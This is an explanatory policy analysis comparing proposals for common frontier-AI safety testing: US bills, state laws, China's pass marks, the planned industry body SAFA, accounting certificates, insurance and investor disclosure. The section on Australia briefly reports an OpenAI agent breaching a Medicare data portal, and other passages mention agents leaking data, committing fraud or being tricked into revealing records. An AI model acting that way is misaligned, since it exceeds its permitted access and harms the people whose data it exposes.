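Three bills would write federal testing into law. Two Republican representatives proposed the first version of the FRONTIER Act in July with Democratic support (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Lori Trahan, a Democrat, now leads a revised version. Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. Two Democratic representatives and one Republican published an outline of the SAFE AI Act in November, followed by a discussion draft.

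*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three bills, all of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
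| Who sets the standard | Developers, with no binding federal safety standards | Federal licensing, with approval before release | The government |
| Stronger state laws | Survive | Survive | Survive |

The FRONTIER Act would do the least to make safety claims comparable. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the July version covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and adds duties as developers get bigger. A "large" developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, would have to publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly audit of whether it followed that framework. Only a "very large" developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, would also need a licensed verifier to judge whether its safeguards were good enough. A developer with $2 billion in revenue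 and $4 billion in spending could therefore pass every audit with a weak framework that met the federal minimum requirements.

The verifiers' benchmark is also vague. In the July version, safeguards are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose two verifiers agree that Tern will bring $5 billion in benefits and that a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion. One puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1 in 10,000, for an expected cost of $100 million, and approves the safeguards. The other puts it at 1 in 100, for an expected cost of $10 billion, and rejects them. Nobody has a reliable way to show which estimate is right, so a developer would have good reason to look for an optimistic verifier. Under the bill, Congress would receive a yearly report on verifiers' independence from the industry, which might reveal whether developers were doing this but would not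 make the benchmark more precise.

The July version is more precise about emergencies. A verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk has 72 hours to refer it to the Commerce Secretary, who can suspend a model's development, sale or internal use. A provisional order lasts 45 days and a final one 90 days, and the Secretary needs a new finding to renew it. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day. Because an order can cover internal use, the Secretary could stop a model that its developer never intended to sell, which would be hard to do under the EU's market rules.

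The SAFE AI Act draft would go furthest towards a common standard, because government staff would test models against government criteria before internal or external use. It would also let CAISI require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three, but most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. In that time, at the pace the UK institute estimated, models would become able to complete hacking tasks about fourteen times as long. The draft partly allows for this by giving the Secretary emergency powers almost immediately.

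Relying on a single government tester also carries a risk, because there might be no outside verifier with enough access to notice a danger that CAISI's tests missed. The government could reduce that risk by letting independent assessors work alongside its own staff, as METR and others already do at some companies.

None of the three is close to becoming law. By mid-September, committees had cleared 11 AI bills, but none had reached the House floor, as reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Any bill that doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January will have to start again in the next one.

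### State laws and the argument over pre-emption

While Congress debates, California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on frontier developers' transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The institute thinks regulation should start with mandatory transparency, because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

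California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and puts its main duties on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must publish frameworks explaining how they use national and international standards and accepted industry practice. The state cannot block a model. New York's RAISE Act was originally stricter, but the state rewrote it to follow California's law more closely. The act takes effect in January 2027 and creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator.

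Federal lawmakers have also copied California, which can't impose its standard on anyone else but was the first to write usable text. The July FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk, which uses thresholds of 50 deaths or serious injuries and $1 billion in damage, is nearly the same as SB 53's. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes signs of a consensus forming around published safety frameworks. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), from the Carnegie Endowment, argues that how California carries out its law matters for the rest of the US and the world.

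Even similar laws differ in ways that matter to a company in trouble. The deadlines for reporting an incident are an example.

| Rule | Time allowed to report a serious incident |
|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours |
| EU Code of Practice | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

The definition of an incident varies too. Suppose a thief copies Tern's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and nobody is hurt. Under the EU code, Larkfield would have five days to report this as a serious security breach. SB 53 counts stolen weights as a critical safety incident only if the theft leads to death or injury. The summary of the July FRONTIER Act includes stolen weights without mentioning injury. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that such definitions can take years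 to settle. Four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, the definition of a reportable incident was still unsettled.

Differences like these are the main argument for *pre-emption*, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. Londono (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that a federal AI law has to be "unifying" because a patchwork of state rules is costly and confusing. Several federal proposals in 2026 included pre-emption. The Great American AI Act would have overridden state laws on model development for three years, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The July FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from adding duties on transparency, audits or incident reports, and its summary named the California, New York and Illinois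 laws as targets. A Senate draft reported in September would also have overridden state laws and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

By December, none of the three leading bills overrode stronger state laws. Rep. Sara Jacobs, one of the SAFE AI Act's sponsors, calls it "a floor – not a ceiling" in her office's announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). This is the same idea as the common baseline in ESG reporting.

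A federal baseline seems better than pre-emption for now. Three state laws with similar text cost companies far less than three unrelated ones would, and the existing laws differ mostly in deadlines and definitions. Pre-emption would remove those differences, but it would also remove the state rules even if the federal law were weak. The case for pre-emption would be stronger if states began to require different safety tests for the same model. California already has a way to limit duplicate incident reporting, since its emergency services office may accept compliance with a federal rule that is at least equivalent to the state's.

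### China's pass marks and Australia's plans

China has the most explicit numerical tests of any large market. Companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public generally must pass a security assessment and register with the authorities, so the government can block a service. The technical document *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service* (2024) sets out what to test, and China has since made it a national standard. It lists 31 risks, many of which concern banned political content, discrimination or the rights of others.

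Under the 2024 document, the developer builds a bank of test questions. The model must refuse at least 95 per cent of a sample of questions it should not answer, and no more than 5 per cent of a sample of questions it should answer. The second limit is sensible because it stops a developer from passing with a model that refuses almost everything.

A fixed pass mark still leaves room for luck. Suppose Tern's true refusal rate for forbidden questions is 93 per cent, and it passes if it answers no more than 15 out of 300. It has about a 10 per cent chance of passing on one random sample, but about a 40 per cent chance if the developer can draw five separate samples and report the best result. A standard therefore needs to specify how many samples the developer may draw, as well as the pass mark.

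Other countries are unlikely to adopt the Chinese tests, because so many of the answers depend on Chinese law. The tests also barely address the dangers that frontier frameworks track. China's *AI Safety Governance Framework*, whose second version came out in 2025, covers loss of control and AI help with weapons, but it is guidance without pass marks. China and other countries are more likely to agree on those subjects than on political content, though China would have to let foreigners see some of its methods.

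Australia has less influence over developers but a recent reason to act. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal, and the government did not learn of it until September. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government is planning tougher rules. Australia can punish harm on its own territory, but few developers would redesign their tests for a market of its size. It would probably get better evidence about models by requiring results from tests that larger countries already use than by designing its own. New Zealand made a similar choice when it proposed replacing its own climate standard with the ISSB's.

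### The network of AI institutes

The international network of AI institutes has technical knowledge but no power to enforce anything, which is the opposite of China's problem. Its founding members in November 2024 were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. China was not a founding member. In late 2025 the network changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which describes its work more narrowly.

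The members have run joint tests to see whether different institutes get the same results. In the first, institutes tested Meta's open model Llama 3.1 405B on general knowledge, hallucination and performance in several languages. They found that seemingly minor differences in method could affect the results. A second exercise tested models in more languages. A third, in 2025, tested agents, including the risk that they would leak data, commit fraud or help with hacking, and was meant to improve testing methods, not to rank models.

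This is similar to what NanoDefine did for laboratories that measured nanomaterials. The network's best-practice guidance of July 2026 covers the settings that make results differ, so it is the nearest thing to an international text on how to run a test. The network's members have reason to use the guidance because they helped write it, but developers and private testers can ignore it. Secrecy will also limit which tests the members share with one another.

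### Who could set a baseline that others adopt

The ISSB's standards spread because one body wrote the text and securities regulators, working through IOSCO, could put it into law. AI has no equivalent of IOSCO. The network's members mostly test models, while other offices in their countries write and enforce the rules. A common baseline would therefore need a link between the network's members and those offices.

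SB 53 already provides a modest way to promote a common standard. If the network recommended a minimum number of attempts for each hacking task, a large developer would have to consider that advice when explaining how its framework used international standards. The developer could still decline to follow it, but readers would learn something from its reasons. The July FRONTIER Act had a similar requirement for developers' frameworks. The EU could refer to the same guidance in its code of practice or in a later harmonised standard. These governments could do all this without first agreeing on an acceptable level of risk.

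The US is the only government that could quickly impose common thresholds on its own, because most of the leading developers are American. If the SAFE AI Act passed, a model that failed a federal test might never reach customers in Europe or Australia, even if those governments had no test of their own. They would still want to know what the American test covered. American policy also changes with its leadership, as the SEC's climate rule did, and other countries may hesitate to rely on a testing centre that Congress has not established in law. Chinese developers would be outside the system unless they wanted access to the American market, and anyone could still download their open models.

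Public action is most likely to add to fragmentation when governments choose slightly different versions of the same rule. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations is above the EU's threshold for systemic risk but below the thresholds in California and the July FRONTIER Act. The July bill would have let a federal official raise its thresholds, so two that matched at first could later differ. Governments may have good reasons to disagree about how much risk to accept, but they have much less reason to use different incident forms or rules for counting attempts. They could start by accepting one incident report in all three places, with the shortest of the three deadlines and a few extra fields for local law.

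## Companies, professions and investors that could bring about a common standard

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to write common safety standards through a new body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). They hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, but by early December there was no public sign of a launch. Accountants, insurers, large customers and investors could also push developers towards a common standard. None of these groups can pass a law, so their influence depends on what a developer would lose by refusing to adopt the standard.

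### From Hassabis's essay to SAFA

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (July 2026), Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, called for an American standards body funded mostly by industry. Its board would include independent experts and representatives of open-source AI. The body would choose benchmarks and treat any model that scored above certain thresholds as "Frontier-class". California and EU laws instead use the amount of computing used in training, so a powerful model trained with little computing could be covered by the new body's tests but not by those laws.

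At first, developers would voluntarily share their models up to 30 days before release. Once the tests proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before it could be offered in the US. The body would update the tests perhaps every quarter and eventually write secret ones, so that developers could not train their models to pass. Hassabis would also let the body coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if the risks became serious enough.

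*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (Axios, 2026) reports that Hassabis wanted the watchdog running before the end of the year. The White House considered a version under the SEC, but *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. OpenAI confirmed in mid-September that it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google.

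Most of what outsiders know about SAFA comes from unnamed people who spoke to the news site The Information. The fullest account of that reporting is in Chinese, by 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. It lists four tasks:

- supporting outside tests of models before release
- setting rules for how developers report safety and security incidents
- specifying how developers should carry out their earlier voluntary commitments
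- qualifying auditors and audit firms

The last task would settle who qualifies as an auditor under the White House accord, but probably not before the companies hire their first auditors, which they agreed to do by December 31.

The working group had not decided whether SAFA should run tests itself. Some members thought that CAISI, the government's testing centre, lacked the resources to test increasingly complex models, but they had not agreed on how to divide the work. Membership was also undecided. Meta and many developers of open models were not expected to be in the first round of assessments, although the standards could apply to their models later if those models became capable enough.

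The group discussed Beth Barnes, who founded METR, as a possible science adviser. Her experience would be valuable, but METR already assesses two of SAFA's three founders, so she could end up advising on the qualifications her own organisation would need. It isn't clear whether the group had approached her.

### What gives FINRA its force

Hassabis took the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) as a model. It is a private nonprofit that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers, licenses them and resolves disputes. Its members' fees pay for it (Constellation Research, *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?*, 2026).

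FINRA's power comes from securities law. Nearly every firm that buys and sells securities for the American public has to join, so a firm that FINRA expels generally can't stay in that business. The SEC reviews FINRA's rules, hears appeals against its penalties and can discipline FINRA itself.

| | FINRA | SAFA, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Compulsory for most brokers that serve the public | Voluntary, with no settled list |
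| Outside supervision | The SEC | None |
| Penalties | Fines, suspension and expulsion | Not set out |
| Funding | Members' fees | Probably its members |

Suppose SAFA told Larkfield, the invented developer, to delay its model Tern for three months because of weak safeguards. The delay would cost Larkfield $200 million in lost sales, while leaving SAFA would cost it $50 million in lost customers, so Larkfield would do better to leave. If US law required developers to be members of SAFA to sell there, Larkfield would lose its entire American business by leaving, and it would almost certainly accept the delay.

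Without a supervisor, SAFA would also lack an outside check on whether its rules protected the public or only its members. American courts have given securities self-regulators some protection from antitrust claims because the SEC oversees them. Without similar oversight, three rivals that agreed to delay their models, or to set terms for others, could not count on the same protection.

FINRA's record shows that legal force isn't enough either. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in the first year after FINRA gained the power to label high-risk brokerages as "restricted", it labeled none, although a consulting firm identified at least 13 that seemed to deserve it. A former head of enforcement at FINRA has said that its fines are too low and that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay them than to comply.

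FINRA tries to limit the industry's influence by having more public governors than industry ones on its board. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, doubt that this is enough, since public members can develop conflicts of interest. They would let AI companies pay for shared testing equipment, but not for writing the standards or defining what counts as safe. They also want developers to commit money and access to their models for several years at a time, so that a company could not withdraw either after a bad result.

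This is a better design than a single body funded by the companies it judges, but someone other than those companies would have to pay for the standards. SAFA could publish common incident forms while still funded by its members, but that funding would be a much greater concern if SAFA decided which models were safe to release.

### Supporters, Meta and Nvidia

Supporters like the proposal partly because a private body could hire technical staff and change its tests faster than a government agency. Industry would also fund the body. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed the idea, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk praised it. David Sacks, the administration's former chief AI adviser, preferred it to direct government regulation.

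SAFA's supporters disagree somewhat about the eventual arrangement. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted a federal agency that could block a model from the first day, as the aviation regulator can ground a plane. Altman favoured an American-led international forum modelled on the nuclear watchdog. SAFA therefore looks more like a fallback than a first choice for Amodei.

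Meta and Nvidia are the most powerful opponents. According to 李, their chief executives, Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang, helped stall the executive order by opposing the proposed regulator. Zuckerberg's exact position is less clear. The Next Web's *Every binding AI review Washington has proposed has come back voluntary* cites a White House official who said Zuckerberg opposed the proposal in a call with President Trump. Another person said Zuckerberg had only asked that the regulator's appointees share Trump's light-touch approach.

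Zuckerberg has argued that market forces and competition will push companies to make their models safe (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*). This is plausible for failures that customers notice, such as an agent deleting their files, but much less plausible for harm to people who aren't customers. Huang told a conference in September that predictions of AI destroying humanity were "not grounded on science". His company, Nvidia, sells chips to most leading developers, so it would probably lose sales if they slowed down.

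Smaller rivals have a different complaint. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the dominant American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails but asks "who writes them, who gets to participate", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

Developers of open models have the most reason to worry about who writes the rules. Under Hassabis's proposal, developers would help fix critical flaws found after release. Larkfield could fix Tern on its own servers within hours, but the developer of an open model can't recall copies that people have downloaded. A rule that required such fixes could exclude open models without mentioning them. In July, 25 companies including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta signed a letter defending open models. OpenAI, Anthropic and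 Google did not sign it (Constantin, 2026, *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*). Microsoft's leaders backed both the standards body and open models, so the two positions are compatible.

Exempting open models altogether would be hard to defend, because a downloaded model is as useful to a criminal as an equally capable closed one, and its safeguards are easier to remove. A fairer rule would apply the same danger thresholds to open and closed models, test open models with their safeguards removed, and give open-model developers a vote on the tests.

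Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, thinks a voluntary start is understandable, but he wants independent audits of whether companies meet the standards and a clear plan for making the system compulsory. Without such a plan, SAFA's founders could keep the system voluntary indefinitely.

### Other places to write a standard

SAFA's founders already belong to the Frontier Model Forum, which Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft set up in 2023 to develop and share safety practices. The forum has helped give the industry a common vocabulary, but its members still use different thresholds and tests. One person who had worked with the forum told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about risk by creating a new organisation, which may not solve the problem. SAFA would need to do something the forum has not done, such as refusing to recognise an unqualified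 auditor.

Another drafting process is more open. In June 2026 INCITS, an American standards committee, invited companies, officials, academics and civil society groups to help write a risk management framework for frontier AI, according to ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026). ANSI, which accredits the committee, requires a balance of interests and a way to appeal. The process partly answers Gomez's complaint, but it will probably be slower than an agreement among three companies. SAFA could avoid some duplication by adopting the committee's text for risk management and concentrating on incident reports and auditors.

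The White House accord offers a third venue, and it has an important advantage over SAFA because Meta and Nvidia signed it. Trump said of the companies, "They're going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). If the signatories agree on standards at their regular meetings, SAFA may end up competing with a group that includes its founders.

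### Accountants and SOC 2

Many software buyers already demand a SOC 2 report, which is based on a private standard from the American accountants' body, the AICPA. An accountant examines a company's controls over its systems and customers' data against the AICPA's criteria. Every report covers security, and the company can add availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. A "type 2" report covers whether the controls worked over a period, usually several months, rather than only whether they were well designed on one day.

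SOC 2 spread because large customers asked suppliers for it, and suppliers found one report cheaper than answering each customer's questions separately. No general law requires it, so its spread is good evidence that a profession can establish a common standard without a government, as long as customers know what to ask for.

The AICPA's joint offering with AIUC pairs SOC 2 with AIUC-1, a certification standard for AI agents. If Larkfield sold a customer-service agent, a buyer could use the SOC 2 report to check whether Larkfield had restricted its employees' access to customer records. The AIUC-1 certificate would cover risks such as an attacker tricking the agent into revealing those records. Procurement departments that already ask for SOC 2 could fairly easily ask for AIUC-1 too.

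Accountants would also bring rules on independence and discipline that most AI evaluators lack. But the offering is too new to have much of a record. Two clean SOC 2 reports also may not be comparable, because companies choose which optional subjects to include and design their own controls. The pairing is meant for agents that businesses buy, so it would not show whether Tern could help someone attack a power grid.

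### Insurers that price by certificate

Insurers have a more direct incentive to find out whether certification reduces risk, because they pay more claims if it doesn't. AIUC and other insurers could charge certified companies lower premiums.

Suppose 7 in 100 uncertified agents lead to a $1 million claim each year, compared with 4 in 100 certified ones. The insurer expects to pay $70,000 a year for each uncertified agent and $40,000 for each certified one, so it can charge up to $30,000 less a year to insure a certified agent. For that discount, a company would get its agent certified if certification cost $20,000 a year, but not if it cost $50,000, unless the certificate also brought in customers.

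The insurer first has to learn that the claim rates differ. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level, it would need a year of data on about 900 agents in each group. Few insurers are likely to insure that many comparable agents yet. AIUC-1 also changes every quarter, so a year of claims would mix several versions of the certificate. Until insurers have more data, a discount will mostly reflect their judgement about the standard. AIUC's judgement is less independent than most, because it also earns money from the certificates.

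Insurers can also refuse to cover AI. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to use standard wording from Verisk, an insurance data company, that excludes generative AI from general liability policies. An exclusion by itself gives a company no reason to prefer a particular certificate, but it could create demand for specialist cover, and insurers selling that cover could require a particular certificate.

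Insurance will probably work best for frequent, moderate losses. If a policy pays at most $50 million, a $5 billion disaster costs the insurer no more than a $50 million one, so the insurer has little financial reason to spend more on preventing the larger disaster, which is the kind that matters most for frontier models.

### Large buyers and gatekeepers

A single customer rarely has enough influence to choose a developer's standard. If the developer Larkfield has $2 billion in annual revenue, a hospital that pays it $1 million accounts for 0.05 per cent of that. A purchasing group of 400 such hospitals would account for 20 per cent, and Larkfield would probably rather get the certificate they required than lose them all. But the hospitals would have to agree on one certificate, because asking for different ones would add to the fragmentation.

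Payment cards show how quickly a few gatekeepers can impose a common standard without a government having to write it. In the early 2000s, Visa, Mastercard and other card companies had separate security programmes for the shops that accepted their cards. In 2004 they agreed on one standard, PCI DSS, which they enforce through contracts with banks, and the banks pass the requirements on to shops. A shop that refuses risks losing the ability to take cards.

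The nearest equivalents to the card companies in AI are the cloud companies that sell access to other developers' models, chiefly Amazon, Google and Microsoft. They could require every model on their platforms to come with the same test report. But unlike the card companies, which did not run shops, the cloud companies also make their own models and have invested in leading developers. A smaller developer could reasonably suspect them of choosing tests to favour their own products. The cloud companies could also do little about models that a developer sells directly or uses only internally.

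### Investors and Anthropic's share offering

Investors would need to know what to ask companies to disclose. Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings AI companies together with researchers and civil society groups, published draft disclosure recommendations in July 2026. Recommendations like these could meet that need, as the TCFD's did for climate reporting. But the TCFD had the backing of financial regulators and BlackRock. Partnership on AI can't compel anyone to report, so its draft will matter only if large investors or regulators adopt it.

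Investors could also get information through securities law. In December 2025 the SEC's Investor Advisory Committee recommended guidance under which companies would define what they mean by AI, describe how their boards oversee it, and report its material effects on their operations and customers. The committee can only advise the SEC, and its approach would let each company define AI for itself, which would make the companies' reports harder to compare.

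Anthropic's planned share offering would put the company's safety claims under stricter rules than those for a blog post. A company that offers shares to the American public has to describe its business, finances, legal disputes and main risks in a prospectus. Investors can sue the company if the prospectus contains a material misstatement or omits something needed to keep it from misleading readers, and they don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. The legal protection for companies' forecasts doesn't cover initial public offerings.

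Anthropic might therefore have to disclose how misuse of its models, a serious incident or a new law could hurt its business. It would probably also have to disclose any safety delay that it expected to reduce revenue noticeably. Lawyers would look closely at statements that are accurate but incomplete, such as Anthropic's claim in August that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. In a prospectus, Anthropic might have to add its private estimate, a speedup of just under two times, if a reasonable investor would consider it important.

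A prospectus would still leave out much of what a safety researcher wants. For example, it doesn't need to give the number of attempts in a hacking test. Companies often protect themselves with long lists of generic risks. Anthropic is also a Delaware public benefit corporation, so it must report to shareholders at least every two years on how it has pursued its public purpose. The law lets such a company commit to an outside standard for that report but doesn't require this.

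Financial materiality creates a further problem because shareholders bear only part of the damage a company can cause. In American law, whether an uncertain event is material depends on both its probability and its size. Suppose Larkfield is worth $50 billion, and Tern has a 1 in 200 chance each year of causing a catastrophe that destroys the company and does $1 trillion of damage. Shareholders can lose at most $50 billion, so their expected loss is $250 million a year, or 0.5 per cent of the company's value. The expected damage to everyone is $5 billion a year, twenty times as much. Investors may well want to know about the risk, but they have a financial reason to pay for only a small part of the precautions the risk warrants.

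The same test can also produce different disclosures about the same danger. A likely $1 billion loss would be 2 per cent of Larkfield's value and hard to leave out. For a $2 trillion company with an identical model, the same loss would be 0.05 per cent of its value. The larger company might reasonably leave it out, and a reader comparing the two reports could conclude that the larger company's model was safer.

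### Why investor demand worked better for ESG

The asset managers that pushed for common ESG standards owned shares in most large listed companies, so those companies had good reason to listen. Frontier developers have fewer investors, and some of the largest are also their suppliers. Nvidia sells them chips, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell them computing power. These investors would lose money from any slowdown in AI development.

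Anthropic's offering could bring in the same asset managers that shaped ESG reporting. They would have less influence this time if the other developers remained private or were small parts of much larger companies. Index funds also can't easily threaten to sell, although they can vote. Even in ESG reporting, investors needed regulators to make the standards binding.

Private pressure is therefore most likely to produce a common standard for business agents. Buyers, insurers and accountants all worry about leaked data and costly mistakes, and the AICPA's offering gives them one package to ask for. For frontier models, SAFA could probably persuade its members to use the same incident forms and auditor qualifications, because these are a small burden. A rule that could delay a release would need a penalty larger than the profit from ignoring it. SAFA's founders could create part of that penalty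 by contract. For instance, each could deposit $500 million and forfeit it if it released a model against SAFA's decision. They would still need a way to include developers that never signed.
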